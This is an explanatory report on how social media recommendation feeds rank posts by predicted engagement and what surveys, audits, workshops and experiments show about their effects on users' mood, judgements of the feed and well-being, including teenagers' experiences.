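# How People Experience Social Media Recommendation Feeds, and What the Feeds Do to Mood and Well-Being

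## What is a recommendation feed, and how do researchers study how it feels?

A recommendation feed is a stream of posts that software chooses and orders for each user by predicting what that user will respond to. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn and X (formerly Twitter) all run at least one. Many users say that the posts swing between lighthearted and distressing, that they end up in moods they did not choose, and that they have little control over what appears. Judging whether the software causes any of this requires some understanding of how it orders posts and what surveys and experiments can establish.

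### From followed accounts to the whole platform

In the 2000s a social media feed worked much like a subscription: people followed friends or public figures and saw what those accounts posted. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, neither Facebook nor Twitter at first had a way to share someone else's post. Once they added one, a post could spread from follower to follower, well beyond its author's audience. Posts still usually appeared newest first. A feed that shows only posts from followed accounts, in that order, is called a chronological feed.

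Twitter and Instagram both began ranking their feeds in 2016. At the time, Instagram users saw only about 30% of the posts in their feeds, so the order largely determined which posts they saw. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, gives a similar reason for ranking in its *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card*, saying that as more people joined and shared more, most users could no longer get through everything.

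That change reordered posts from accounts people had picked. A later change replaced many of those posts with ones from accounts they had never followed. The best-known example is TikTok's For You page, a scrolling feed of short videos from across the platform. American users spend more than 70% of their TikTok time on it, according to the antitrust opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Instagram's Explore page is a grid of photos and videos from accounts the user does not yet follow, according to *Instagram Ranking Explained* (2023) by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. For each visit to Explore, the software gathers up to 1,500 candidates, cuts them to 100 with a quick model, and ranks those with a slower, more precise one.

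The older Meta apps have moved the same way. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans now spend 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most of the rest goes to short videos that strangers posted and software recommended.

Instagram still has a chronological view of followed accounts for those who look for it. Mosseri has said that engagement can fall by half on such a feed and that satisfaction drops sharply, according to *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026), published while Australia was consulting on whether to make platforms offer the option. Switching someone to a chronological feed removes both the strangers' posts and the ranking, so either change could be the reason if that person then feels better or worse.

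### The ranking formula

Before it ranks anything, a platform removes posts that break its rules and picks out a pool of candidates from what may be billions of items. Software then predicts how likely this particular user is to do various things with each candidate, such as liking it, commenting on it or watching it to the end. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, a number that sets how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

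score = (weight A × prediction A) + (weight B × prediction B) + …

The platform puts the highest-scoring posts at the top, then reshuffles some, for example to stop one account from appearing several times in a row. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) call the scoring formula a value model in *Better Feeds*, a guide for platforms and policymakers. The actions in the formula are forms of engagement, meaning anything a user does with a post that the platform records. Ordering posts by predicted engagement is called engagement-based ranking, and platforms favour it partly because every post a user sees gives them a new signal within moments.

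Most large platforms use some variant of this sum. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), by Chen, Wang and colleagues at Meta, gives it as the basic form of Instagram Feed's score, although the live version also multiplies some groups of terms together. Meta tunes the weights in online tests against a few company-wide metrics. TikTok says it combines its predictions of likes, shares, comments and skips into one score per video. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), by LinkedIn's engineers, also describes a weighted combination.

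X has gone further and published its weights. In the 2023 version, a predicted reply counted for 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply was worth 27 expected likes. Li and Gao (2026) note in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that X cut the reply weight to 5 in August 2026 but still adds up the weighted predictions.

As an example of the sum, with invented numbers, suppose a platform predicts three things about a video: the share of it the user will watch (weight 1), the chance of a like (weight 1) and the chance of a comment (weight 5). Two clips are candidates for the next place in the feed.

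| Clip | Share watched (× 1) | Like (× 1) | Comment (× 5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.60 |
| Distressing | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.70 + 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.97 |

The distressing clip ranks first. It loses 0.08 for its lower chance of a like, but gains 0.25 for longer viewing and 0.20 for its higher chance of a comment. Because the score is a sum, a strong prediction for one action can always make up for a weak prediction for another. Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility.

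Neither score measures how the viewer felt. Someone might watch most of the distressing clip out of sympathy, out of alarm, or because it is well made, and the watched share would be 0.70 in each case. A comment also counts the same whether it expresses thanks or disgust.

### Implicit and explicit feedback

Watch time is implicit feedback, meaning that the platform infers a preference from behaviour, whether or not the user meant to express one. Explicit feedback is a signal the user gives on purpose, such as pressing "not interested". TikTok relies heavily on implicit feedback. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that new users don't need to follow anyone, because the software starts inferring their preferences from how long they watch each video. TikTok does have a "not interested" button, but users have to open the share menu or long-press to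 reach it.

Likes are harder to classify. Kaplan and colleagues count them as explicit signals, and pressing the heart is a deliberate act. But Moehring and colleagues list likes as ambiguous, and as impulsive when the viewer has watched only a little of the video. A predicted like also reflects the person as much as the post. On Instagram Feed, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would be a perfect match) between the predicted chance of a like and how often that viewer had liked things in the past.

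Explicit feedback can lower a post's position in the feed. Meta (2023) published a version of the Explore formula that subtracts a term for the chance that the user will ask to see less. If the invented example included such a term, with a "not interested" chance of 0.02 for the funny clip and 0.10 for the distressing one, a weight of 4 would give scores of 0.52 and 0.57, and the distressing clip would still rank first. A weight of 5 would give 0.50 and 0.47, and the funny clip would rank first. The order depends on the weight the company chooses, even when the user's reaction is the same.

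Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists more than two dozen predictions behind the Explore page. They include the chance that a user will spend more than five seconds on a post, save it, follow its author, or leave a video within three seconds. None is a prediction of how the user will feel. The closest are the chances that the user will press "interested" or "not interested".

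Some platforms get a little closer to measuring how a feed feels by surveying users. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time and used the answers in ranking, according to Meta's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021). Only a small fraction of users are asked, so the platform trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual posts. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which means predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation in answers. Asking whether a post was worth someone's time is also different from asking how it made them feel.

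### Mood, judgement and well-being

Momentary mood is how a person feels right now, or just after seeing one post. A judgement of the feed is an opinion about it, such as whether a post was worth seeing, whether the user wants more like it, or whether the app is good. Well-being is how a person is doing over weeks or longer, and researchers usually measure it by life satisfaction or by symptoms of anxiety and depression.

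A person's mood, their judgment of the time they spent on a feed, and their overall life satisfaction can change in different directions. News of a friend's illness may sadden someone who would still want to know about it. An hour of funny clips may cheer someone up but leave them annoyed about the time they spent. Neither experience will necessarily affect the person's life satisfaction a month later.

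Public claims about feeds often confuse satisfaction, mood and well-being. When Mosseri says that satisfaction drops on a chronological feed, he is describing how users judge the feed, which doesn't establish whether their mood or well-being suffers. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can alter how often users say they have had particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom shift satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A feed could therefore regularly upset people without measurably changing their well-being scores.

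### What each method can show

A survey can show how common an experience is if the people who answer it resemble the population. But it relies on their memory, and a single survey cannot separate cause from effect. If heavy users report more anxiety, the feed may have made them anxious, or anxious people may scroll more.

Interviews let people describe what happened, in what order, and what they made of it, which a percentage can't show. Researchers also use them to collect folk theories, the informal explanations that users build for how the software works. In design workshops, participants also sketch or discuss the feed they would rather have, which can reveal wants that no existing button serves. Both methods usually involve a few dozen people at most, often people with something to say on the subject, so researchers can't use them to measure how widespread a complaint is. An idea's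 popularity in a workshop also isn't evidence that it would help.

Experience sampling avoids relying on people's memories of how they felt by asking them short questions on their phones several times a day, such as how they feel now and what they were just doing. Researchers can then compare each person's answers at different moments, which keeps stable differences between cheerful and gloomy people from skewing the results. The order of events remains unclear, since a bad mood may have led someone to open the app.

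Researchers use audits to study what the software delivers. Kaplan and colleagues set up test accounts on simulated phones, had them watch videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, and then copied each account's viewing history onto new accounts. One copy would press "not interested" on the topic while another skipped it. Because the copies began with identical histories, the researchers could attribute later differences between their feeds to these actions. Such an audit can establish how the ranking responds to a signal, but not how the feed affects a person's mood.

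Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, combined an audit with a survey. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets each person's ranked timeline would have shown, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. A browser extension hid the ranked timeline while it gathered the tweets. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and rated how happy, angry, sad or anxious each tweet made them, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. This design measures mood and judgement separately for each tweet and compares the two sets within the same person. However, rating about twenty tweets in a questionnaire is very different from an evening of scrolling, and the study was not designed to measure well-being.

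Randomised experiments are the strongest tool for studying cause and effect over a longer period. Researchers randomly assign people to different feeds, so the groups start out alike on average, and any later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the feed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically test a feature for one or two weeks when deciding whether to launch it, which is short for an outcome that builds up over months. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to keep some users off new designs for at least a year and to publish the results. Even a long experiment usually changes the feeds of only a small group, while their friends and the people who make the posts carry on as before, so it can miss effects that would appear only if everyone switched.

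### Reading effect sizes

One study may score mood from 1 to 5 and another depression from 0 to 27. To compare results, researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary within a group. An effect of 0.15 SD means that two groups' averages differ by 0.15 of that spread.

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.15 standard deviations (SD) moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. A gain of 0.04 SD moves them to about the 52nd. On a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 with an SD of 2 points, these gains would be 0.3 and 0.08 points.

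Detecting effects this small requires large studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 SD at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, a simple two-group experiment needs about 700 people in each group. For 0.04 SD, it needs about 9,800 in each group. An experiment with 300 participants that finds no change in well-being therefore provides very little evidence about effects of either size.

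Effects of the same size in SDs can also describe different things. Milli and colleagues measured their effects against the spread of ratings in the chronological timeline, so 0.2 SD in their study is a difference in reactions to tweets, while 0.2 SD on a depression scale is a difference in symptoms over weeks. Averages also don't show how many people were affected, because an average effect of 0.04 SD could mean that everyone shifted by that amount, or that 4 people in 100 shifted by a full SD and the other 96 did not change.

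## How common are bad and good experiences with feeds?

Estimates of how many people have bad experiences on social media range from 3% to more than 70%. Much of the difference comes from the questions, which cover anything from seeing a single unwelcome post to a person's overall opinion of an app. When researchers also asked about good experiences, more people usually reported those than bad ones.

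### Experiences on different platforms

The University of Southern California's Neely Center has surveyed American adults about their experiences online since 2023, for its Neely Social Media Index. The Neely Center uses the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative panel whose members answer surveys repeatedly. Technology companies had already used the questions internally, according to Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Harm Abatement*, a proposal for how courts could monitor harm from platforms. For each service they use, panel members answer four questions about the past 28 days:

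- "have you personally witnessed or experienced something that affected you negatively" on the service
- "have you witnessed or experienced content that you would consider bad for the world", such as misleading, hateful or needlessly divisive posts
- "have you learned something that was useful or that helped you understand something important"
- "have you experienced a meaningful connection with others", for example by exchanging emotional support

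The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* reports answers from the first wave, which ran from March to May 2023 and had 1,965 respondents. The newest wave in the project's reports ran from 14 October 2024 to 4 January 2025, so it is now almost two years old. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* describes what changed between the two waves. The percentages are shares of each service's users.

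| Experience in the past 28 days | Highest in 2023 | Lowest in 2023 | Highest in the newest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected them negatively | Nextdoor 26.1%, Twitter (now X) 21.2% | LinkedIn 1.6%, FaceTime 2% | X and Facebook |
| Bad for the world | Twitter 31.3%, Facebook 27.7% | FaceTime 1.8%, LinkedIn 2% | X 33%, Facebook 25% |
| Learned something useful | YouTube 47.9%, Pinterest 34.7% | Snapchat 3.5%, online gaming 5% | YouTube 50.9%, with Reddit about level |
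| Meaningful connection | Text messaging 47.5%, FaceTime 45.4% | Pinterest 4.1%, YouTube 8.7% | WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messaging, all above 50% |

X and Facebook still had the two highest rates of content that users considered bad for the world, and the changes since 2023 were within the margin of error. Nextdoor, an app for neighbours, fell from first place to third for personal bad experiences and was the only service with a statistically significant drop.

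Text messaging and FaceTime have no recommendation feed, and their users reported many meaningful connections. FaceTime users also reported very few bad experiences. Ranked feeds alone may not explain the difference from other platforms, because LinkedIn also ranks its feed by predicted engagement, and only 1.6% of its users reported a negative personal experience in 2023. People use LinkedIn for different reasons and see different posts. They may also spend less time on it, and the percentages don't adjust for that. Someone who opened Facebook a hundred times in a month had far more chances of a bad experience than someone who opened LinkedIn twice.

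*How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* (Motyl, 2024) reports that the share of US adults who had a negative personal experience on at least one platform fell from one in three in spring 2023 to 26.75% a year later. Politics was the most common subject, named by 14.5% of adults. Many of those who chose "something else" described insults or suspected scams. More than one in six adults said the experience annoyed them, and smaller groups, each above one in ten, said it angered them, worried them or lowered their trust in other people.

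Motyl suspects that reports fell partly because platforms showed less political content. Reports held steady or rose slightly on X and Instagram, which is evidence against another explanation, that panel members learned that a "yes" leads to more questions, since that should have lowered reports on every platform. Unhappy users may also have left. X lost more than a quarter of its US adult monthly users between early 2023 and January 2025, and anyone who quit because of bad experiences no longer counts towards its rate. The news also affects what people report. In 2023 respondents wrote about a school shooting in Nashville, and a year later they wrote about the war in Gaza.

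Useful experiences were more common than bad ones. About 60% of adults had learned something useful on at least one platform in the past 28 days (Motyl, 2024, *Has social media become more (or less) informative in the last year?*). The share of Reddit users who learned something useful rose almost 20 points in under two years, matching YouTube's by the newest wave. X had the worst results on both questions about negative experiences, but the share of its users who learned something useful rose by about 9 points, possibly because the wave covered the 2024 US election.

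Surveys in other countries put the platforms in a similar order. In Poland, X and Facebook users reported the highest rates of negative experiences and YouTube users reported the most learning, according to Designing Tomorrow, the newsletter that carries the Neely results. *The State of Social* (Angus Reid Institute, 2026) reports that 80% of people in Canada have a positive view of YouTube, 54% of Instagram and 50% of Facebook. Only 24% view X positively, and 54% view it negatively.

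### How much of a feed is negative

The Neely questions record whether something happened at least once in four weeks, not how much of a feed is unpleasant. Between 28 February and 6 March 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 US adults, "On average, what amount of your social media feed is negative and/or distressing?" Respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("none of it") to 7 ("all of it").

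Verasight's *Many Americans say a sizable share of their social feed is negative* reports that 50% of respondents said at least half of their feed was negative or distressing. Another 48% said less than half was, including 16% who said none was. The remaining 2% don't use social media. The margin of error is 3.5 points.

The 50% includes everyone who chose the midpoint, which was the most popular answer at 20%. Some of them may have meant "about half", and others may have been unsure. Without them, 29% placed their feed on the negative side of the scale. If the seven points stand for equal steps from 0% to 100%, the average social media user in the sample described about 41% of the feed as negative or distressing.

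That figure is high, but it relies on people's memories, and a distressing post may be easier to remember than a dull one. The phrase "negative and/or distressing" is also broad enough to cover anything from a gloomy headline to footage of a killing.

### Teenagers and young adults

American teenagers describe their experience much more positively when they judge it as a whole. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 of them, aged 13 to 17, from 25 September to 9 October 2025 (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, April 2026; question wording from Pew Research Center, *Teens & Technology*). For each app, Pew first asked a question such as "Overall, would you say that your experience on TikTok is…", with the answers "mostly positive", "mostly negative" and "about an equal mix of both". It later asked whether what teenagers see there makes them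 feel better or worse about themselves, and whether using the app has "helped or hurt" parts of their lives.

| Teenage users of each app | TikTok | Instagram | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience mostly positive / mostly negative | 69% / 3% | 68% / 3% | 68% / 3% |
| Feel better / worse about themselves | 15% / 3% | 10% / 3% | 13% / 2% |
| Helped / hurt mental health | 19% / 9% | 13% / 11% | 16% / 9% |
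| Helped / hurt sleep | 7% / 37% | 7% / 24% | 6% / 26% |
| Helped / hurt productivity | 16% / 29% | 14% / 21% | 13% / 22% |
| Helped / hurt friendships | 24% / 4% | 36% / 6% | 44% / 7% |

Among teenagers, 71% of TikTok users and 75% of Instagram and Snapchat users said that the app had neither helped nor hurt their mental health. TikTok, whose users spend most of their time on a recommendation feed, had the most complaints about lost sleep and productivity, but also the largest share of users who said that it helped their mental health. A teenager can enjoy the videos and still go to bed too late because of them. These answers are teenagers' own judgments about cause and effect, and someone who sleeps badly for other reasons may blame TikTok.

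Slightly older users seem far more disillusioned. The Harris Poll, a market research firm, found that 79% of Gen Z TikTok users (roughly, people in their teens and twenties) miss the early days of the platform. Fortune (2026) dates the survey to March 2026 and reports that 41% of Gen Z miss having fewer ads and brands on the app and 34% miss its "raw, unfiltered" posts. 43% find TikTok mentally draining and 40% find it overwhelming, according to Agile Brand Guide's *43% find TikTok mentally draining, and 40% find it overwhelming* (2026), and a quarter wish it had never existed.

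Part of the gap between Harris and Pew comes from what they measured. People can miss an earlier TikTok and still enjoy the app. "Mentally draining" may describe tiredness after an hour of funny clips as well as distress. According to Tubefilter's *Gen Z's negative feelings about TikTok are starting to affect their usage*, 72% said the videos feel staged or performative, which is a complaint about quality, and 65% use the app every day. Harris's summary page gives no sample size, margin of error or question wording, so its percentages deserve less weight than Pew's.

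### Who reports more harm, and who reports more benefit

Teenage girls and boys gave Pew broadly similar answers in 2025, with a few exceptions. For example, 33% of girls said they spend too much time on TikTok, compared with 23% of boys. Girls were also more likely to say someone had spread rumours about them on Snapchat (21% against 14%) and TikTok (12% against 7%).

The gap was wider in an earlier Pew survey, which covered social media in general. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, 25% of girls and 14% of boys said social media had hurt their mental health, and 50% of girls and 40% of boys said it had hurt their sleep, according to figures charted by Voronoi, a data-graphics site. Girls and boys were about equally likely to say it had helped them.

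Parents see social media more negatively than their children do. In the 2025 survey by Faverio and colleagues, 24% of parents thought social media had hurt their teenager's mental health and 8% thought it had helped. Among parents whose child uses TikTok, 44% said the child spends too much time on it, compared with 28% of the teenagers themselves.

Adults' experiences of X differ more by politics than teenagers' experiences differ by sex. The Pew Research Center (2025) asked 1,297 adult users between 24 February and 2 March 2025 about their experience of X "these days". Overall, 37% called it mostly positive, 23% mostly negative and 40% neither. Among Republicans, 51% called it mostly positive and 11% mostly negative, compared with 20% and 40% among Democrats. Users with different politics may follow different accounts and so see different posts, or they may see similar posts and react differently.

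People also value different things about social media. The Angus Reid Institute found that in Canada, women, especially those over 54, are more likely than men to see staying in touch with friends and family as a benefit. More men name access to information.

Interviews and diaries show more clearly what the harm consists of. The polling company YouGov worked with 75 UK adults for *Exploring how internet users navigate sensitive and harmful content* (2026), commissioned by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. In October 2025, participants spent five days in an online community, answering questions and uploading up to ten posts that they would rather not have seen or had mixed feelings about. In November, 26 of them took part in text-based focus groups.

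Women and people from minority backgrounds described more encounters with hateful or violent posts than other participants did, and they spoke more about the effects on their well-being and sense of safety. A 60-year-old Muslim man said that after a crime he waits to learn the suspect's colour or religion, "to prepare for the backlash". Some women said misogynistic comments and posts about body image had affected their mental health. When one woman opened X, the first post was a video of a man abusing a donkey, which started playing without warning.

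The same people also liked discovering ideas and creators they would not have searched for, and members of hobby groups, such as a forum for drone pilots, tended to be less frustrated than other participants. Participants often saw sensitive or harmful posts, sometimes every day, but Ofcom's study can't show how common that is in Britain, because the diary task asked them to look for unwelcome posts. YouGov also deliberately recruited people from groups that are more often targets of online hate, and 62 of the 75 participants belonged to at least one.

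### Why the numbers differ

How many teenagers report bad experiences on Instagram depends heavily on the question asked. In Pew's survey, 3% of Instagram users aged 13 to 17 said that what they see there makes them feel worse about themselves. In Instagram's own survey, 21% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen something in the past seven days that made them feel worse about themselves. Lubin and colleagues report that the company disclosed this figure during a lawsuit.

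The surveys covered slightly different ages, but the larger difference is that Pew asked about teenagers' overall experience, while Instagram asked whether something had happened at least once. One post in a week is enough for a "yes" in Instagram's survey, even if a hundred others were enjoyable. Pew's respondents had to weigh everything together, and 25% of them chose "about an equal mix of both". Anyone in that group could also have answered "yes" to Instagram's question, so the two results are compatible. Quoting only one would give a misleading picture of how teenagers feel on Instagram.

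A negative post isn't always harmful. Motyl (2024) read Nextdoor users' accounts of their bad experiences and found that many had learned of crimes near their homes. A follow-up study by Yale's Justice Collaboratory found that such discussions still help people think about their safety. One of Ofcom's participants said she "would not have skipped" distressing footage of children in Gaza.

Other researchers focus on harm. In a 2025 survey reported by 404 Media, three campaign organizations asked people in groups protected by Meta's rules whether they had been "the target of any form of harmful content" on a Meta platform since January 2025. That question leaves out sad or irritating posts, which would count as negative in the Neely index. Ofcom chose the phrase "sensitive content" because people would interpret it in their own ways, and its definition covered anything offensive, distressing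 or upsetting to some people.

Companies use an even narrower standard, counting only posts that break their rules. Facebook once reported that 0.08% of content views broke its bullying and harassment policy, while in surveys 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had been bullied in the past seven days. Lubin and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that company data understate what people experience. Some of the gap exists because Facebook counted views and the surveys counted people. Suppose, hypothetically, that each user sees 1,000 posts a week. At a rate of 0.08%, they would see an average of 0.8 rule-breaking posts a week, and if such posts reached people at random, about 55% of users would see at least one. The surveys also include cruelty that the rules allow and messages that never appear in a feed.

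The surveys use different recall periods. Instagram and the Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, used seven days, while the Neely index uses 28 days. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment on feed ranking, adopted several Neely questions with a two-week period and a "not sure" option. Pew set no time limit for its teenage respondents.

More people have a bad experience over a longer period. If 10% of users had one in any given week, and each week were independent of the last, 34% would have at least one in four weeks. In practice the same people tend to be affected repeatedly, so the four-week figure would fall between 10% and 34%. Motyl (2024) found a correlation of about 0.35 between reporting a bad experience in one survey wave and reporting one in another. People also forget minor annoyances, which lowers the reported figure further, so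 simply multiplying a weekly rate doesn't give the monthly one.

Angus Reid Institute (2026) asked Canadians whether they love, like, dislike or hate an app they use. This scale has no middle option, so the 40% of American X users who told Pew "neither" would have had to choose a positive or negative answer. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), a questionnaire about a single session on a platform, puts "harmful" and "useful" content at opposite ends of one five-point scale. A person who saw plenty of both would probably mark the middle, as would a person who saw neither. The Neely index avoids this problem by asking about good and bad experiences separately.

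People tend to rate social media's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on others. The Up and Up's *Teens vs. Social Media* reports that in Pew's earlier teen survey, 48% said social media has a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14% said so about themselves. Headlines about what young people think of social media often reflect their views of how it affects others. The American Psychiatric Association's *Americans Less Likely than in 2022 to Say Social Media Has Hurt* (2024) reports a similar gap among adults. In a March 2024 poll of 2,204 Americans, people were more likely to say social media had helped them than that it had helped society.

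Teenagers also seem to report less harm when asked about a specific app. In 2025, between 9% and 11% of teenage users said that TikTok, Instagram or Snapchat had hurt their mental health, about half the rate that the earlier survey found for social media as a whole. Some teenagers may attribute the harm to all their apps together rather than to any one of them. Others may be repeating what they have heard about social media, but find that it doesn't fit the app they use.

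### Feeds compared with the rest of an app

Most of these questions cover a whole platform, including private messages, comments, searches and profiles as well as the feed. A panel member who reports a bad experience on Instagram may be thinking of an insult in a private message, which no ranking formula selected. Verasight asked specifically about the feed, but it didn't ask about anything else for comparison.

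In a leaked Facebook study, more than 70% of users said they had seen content they wanted to see less of, often within the first five minutes of scrolling and several times in a session, according to Lubin and colleagues. Users were judging posts, and may have wanted to see less of something because it bored them or because it distressed them.

Carter, Bickham and colleagues (2023) compared parts of an app directly in the Digital Wellness Lab's *Exploring the Nuances of Social Media Use and Experiences*. Between 18 and 30 May 2023, they surveyed 1,505 Americans aged 15 to 22, recruited from online panels with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. The survey software picked one platform each respondent had used recently, then one part of it, such as messages or a short-video feed. Respondents said whether time spent there over the past seven days had made several things better or worse.

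| Worse / better after using | Messages | Search | Stories | Short-video feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mood | 4% / 55% | 12% / 47% | 5% / 48% | 11% / 61% |
| Stress | 12% / 36% | 11% / 32% | 10% / 32% | 13% / 48% |
| Attention span | 27% / 15% | 23% / 30% | 23% / 28% | 40% / 27% |
| Feelings about their body | 13% / 23% | 20% / 25% | 20% / 23% | 25% / 23% |
| Relationships | 3% / 61% | 9% / 26% | 10% / 39% | 6% / 29% |

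Short-video feeds had the largest share of people whose mood improved. Compared with the other parts, significantly more people said these feeds relieved their stress, but significantly more also said their attention had suffered. Only 29% said short videos left their mood unchanged, compared with 41% to 47% elsewhere, so these feeds seem to change people's mood more often, for better or worse. The body image figures were worse for short videos, but the differences were not statistically significant.

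Carter and colleagues asked about negative experiences, giving "uncomfortable, unsafe" as examples. The share of people who had ever had one was highest for messages, at 45%, compared with 35% for short-video feeds, 24% for stories and 22% for search. But of the people who had ever had one on short-video feeds, 46% had one in the past week, compared with 21% for messages. Multiplying the two shares gives the percentage of people who had a negative experience in the past week, which was about 16% for short-video feeds, 9% for messages and 8% each for search and stories.

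Short-video feeds improved the most moods but also had the highest share of people with a recent bad experience, about one in six within a week. The groups were small. The published percentages imply that about 162 people answered for short-video feeds and 26 of them had a recent bad experience. The categories also don't separate feeds cleanly. Search includes Instagram's Explore page, which software fills with recommendations, and the lab's examples of short-video feeds are YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and Snapchat Spotlight, but not TikTok's For You page.

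## What do people mean when they say a feed gives them mood swings?

People who say a feed gives them mood swings may mean that the posts jump from one emotional tone to another, or that their own mood does. Emotional volatility is how sharply the tone changes from one post to the next. Emotional mismatch happens when a post's tone doesn't fit the user's state when it appears. A feed can have one without the other. For example, ten sad posts in a row have no volatility, but each is a mismatch for someone who opened the app to cheer up. Survey questions like the Neely Center's, which ask whether someone had a bad experience in the past 28 days, measure neither, because they don't cover what came before the post or how the person was feeling.

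### Seven workshops on feeds and mental health

The fullest account of the complaint is in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* by Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026). Between March and July 2024, they held seven design workshops with 21 adults who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They accepted self-diagnosis as well as formal diagnosis because stigma and lack of money keep some people from getting assessed. They recruited through X, Instagram, Reddit, university mailing lists and contacts from earlier studies. Participants were between 18 and 55, with an average age of 25.5. Thirteen were women, 17 were white, and all had at least some college education. All but two used platforms such as Instagram, YouTube or TikTok more than once a week.

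Each workshop lasted about two hours and had two to four participants. Four groups met in person and three on Zoom. Participants first wrote down things that happen on their feeds and placed each on a board. One axis ran from "always" to "never", and the other from "like" to "dislike", based on how the experience affected their mental well-being. They then designed the platform they would rather have.

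To put people at ease, the researchers took paraphrased notes instead of recording the discussions. They also photographed what participants made. The paper's quotations come from either those notes or participants' own writing, so some may be closer to the researchers' wording than to what a participant said.

Milton and colleagues chose people with mental illness because they bear more of the harm and, in the researchers' view, are more attuned to emotional changes. That is a sensible way to learn how a feed could upset someone, but without a comparison group, the workshops can't show whether people without these conditions have the same experiences. The researchers also asked participants to think about their well-being throughout, which probably brought out more emotional episodes than a neutral question would have.

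### Heavy posts at the wrong moment

Participants explained their mood swings mainly by saying that the software doesn't understand what one of them called "emotional weight". Milton and colleagues call this folk theory "emotional mismatch". It holds that a feed treats a breakup, a joke and a video about self-harm as interchangeable, so a painful post can appear at any point without warning. One participant said that recommendations "don't always match the mood at the time". Another often saw a "heavy video" about mental health when they first opened an app, and said it affected their "whole mood" for the day.

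The participants used "mood swings" to describe both the feed and themselves. Some wanted to split their recommendations into separate feeds with fewer mood swings, while others wanted to adjust their feed in real time when they felt their own mood start to swing. The participants thought the feed's swings caused their own, but a viewer's mood can stay level while the posts change abruptly, and it can fall during a run of uniform posts.

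The theory is partly right about the software. Meta does not list users' feelings among the things it predicts for Instagram's Explore page, but the ranking can still favour distressing videos if they hold attention.

Other interviews support the idea that the same post can affect someone differently on different days. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, one person said that self-harm content could set off severe symptoms when they were "not in a good mindset" and unprepared for it. At other times they could tolerate it, and they found some posts helpful. The young migrants interviewed for *A qualitative study of young migrants' encounters with suicide and self-harm content* had nearly always come across such content by accident, and most said it lowered their mood. Some had seen so much of it that they no longer reacted strongly.

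The claim that one video can affect someone's mood for a whole day is harder to check. In an experiment on X, researchers moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds, which changed how angry and sad they felt while scrolling. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports no significant difference in emotions after the experiment ended, so the effects were probably short-lived. But these results are averages over many people and posts, so an especially painful video could still ruin one person's day, and the people in Milton's workshops may be more vulnerable to that than the average X user.

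Participants did not want to eliminate mismatches. Some valued seeing "other people's hyper-specific experiences", because a stranger's account of a problem they shared made them feel understood. One valued posts about disability and personal struggles. Another, who had described the heavy videos, said such posts could be worthwhile when the content suited their state at the time. Unexpected finds also gave people something to send to friends and family.

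A filter that removed every sad post would therefore take away some of what these users like. They mostly complained about when the posts appeared and having no say in it. Milton and colleagues treat this as part of a broader problem they call entanglement, in which users can't connect what they do on a platform with how their feed changes and how it makes them feel.

### Teenagers and the "content soup"

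Teenagers in one study described much flatter feelings on Instagram. *I Just Don't Care Enough To Be Interested* (Landesman, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) studied 25 Americans aged 15 to 17 who used Instagram for more than 30 minutes a day. The researchers first taught them to notice and name their emotions using a chart called the Mood Meter. Then, for about a week, five minutes after a teenager opened Instagram, an app on their phone surveyed them about what they were feeling and why. It sent at most one survey every three hours and five a day, and participants answered 16 on average. Finally, each teenager scrolled through Instagram during a video interview while describing their thoughts and feelings aloud.

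The teenagers mostly described tedium. Landesman and colleagues use the term "content soup" for the irrelevant posts that the teenagers waded through to find something worth seeing. A 16-year-old boy called it "fluff". Teenagers opened Instagram because they were bored, were often bored while using it, and closed it because they were bored. A 17-year-old girl said she felt neutral on Instagram, even when a video was funny, and had stronger emotions in real life. The researchers concluded that teenagers spent most of their time on the app in a mild emotional state "with little fluctuation". The better moments came mostly from friends, such as when someone found a meme to send to a person who would enjoy it.

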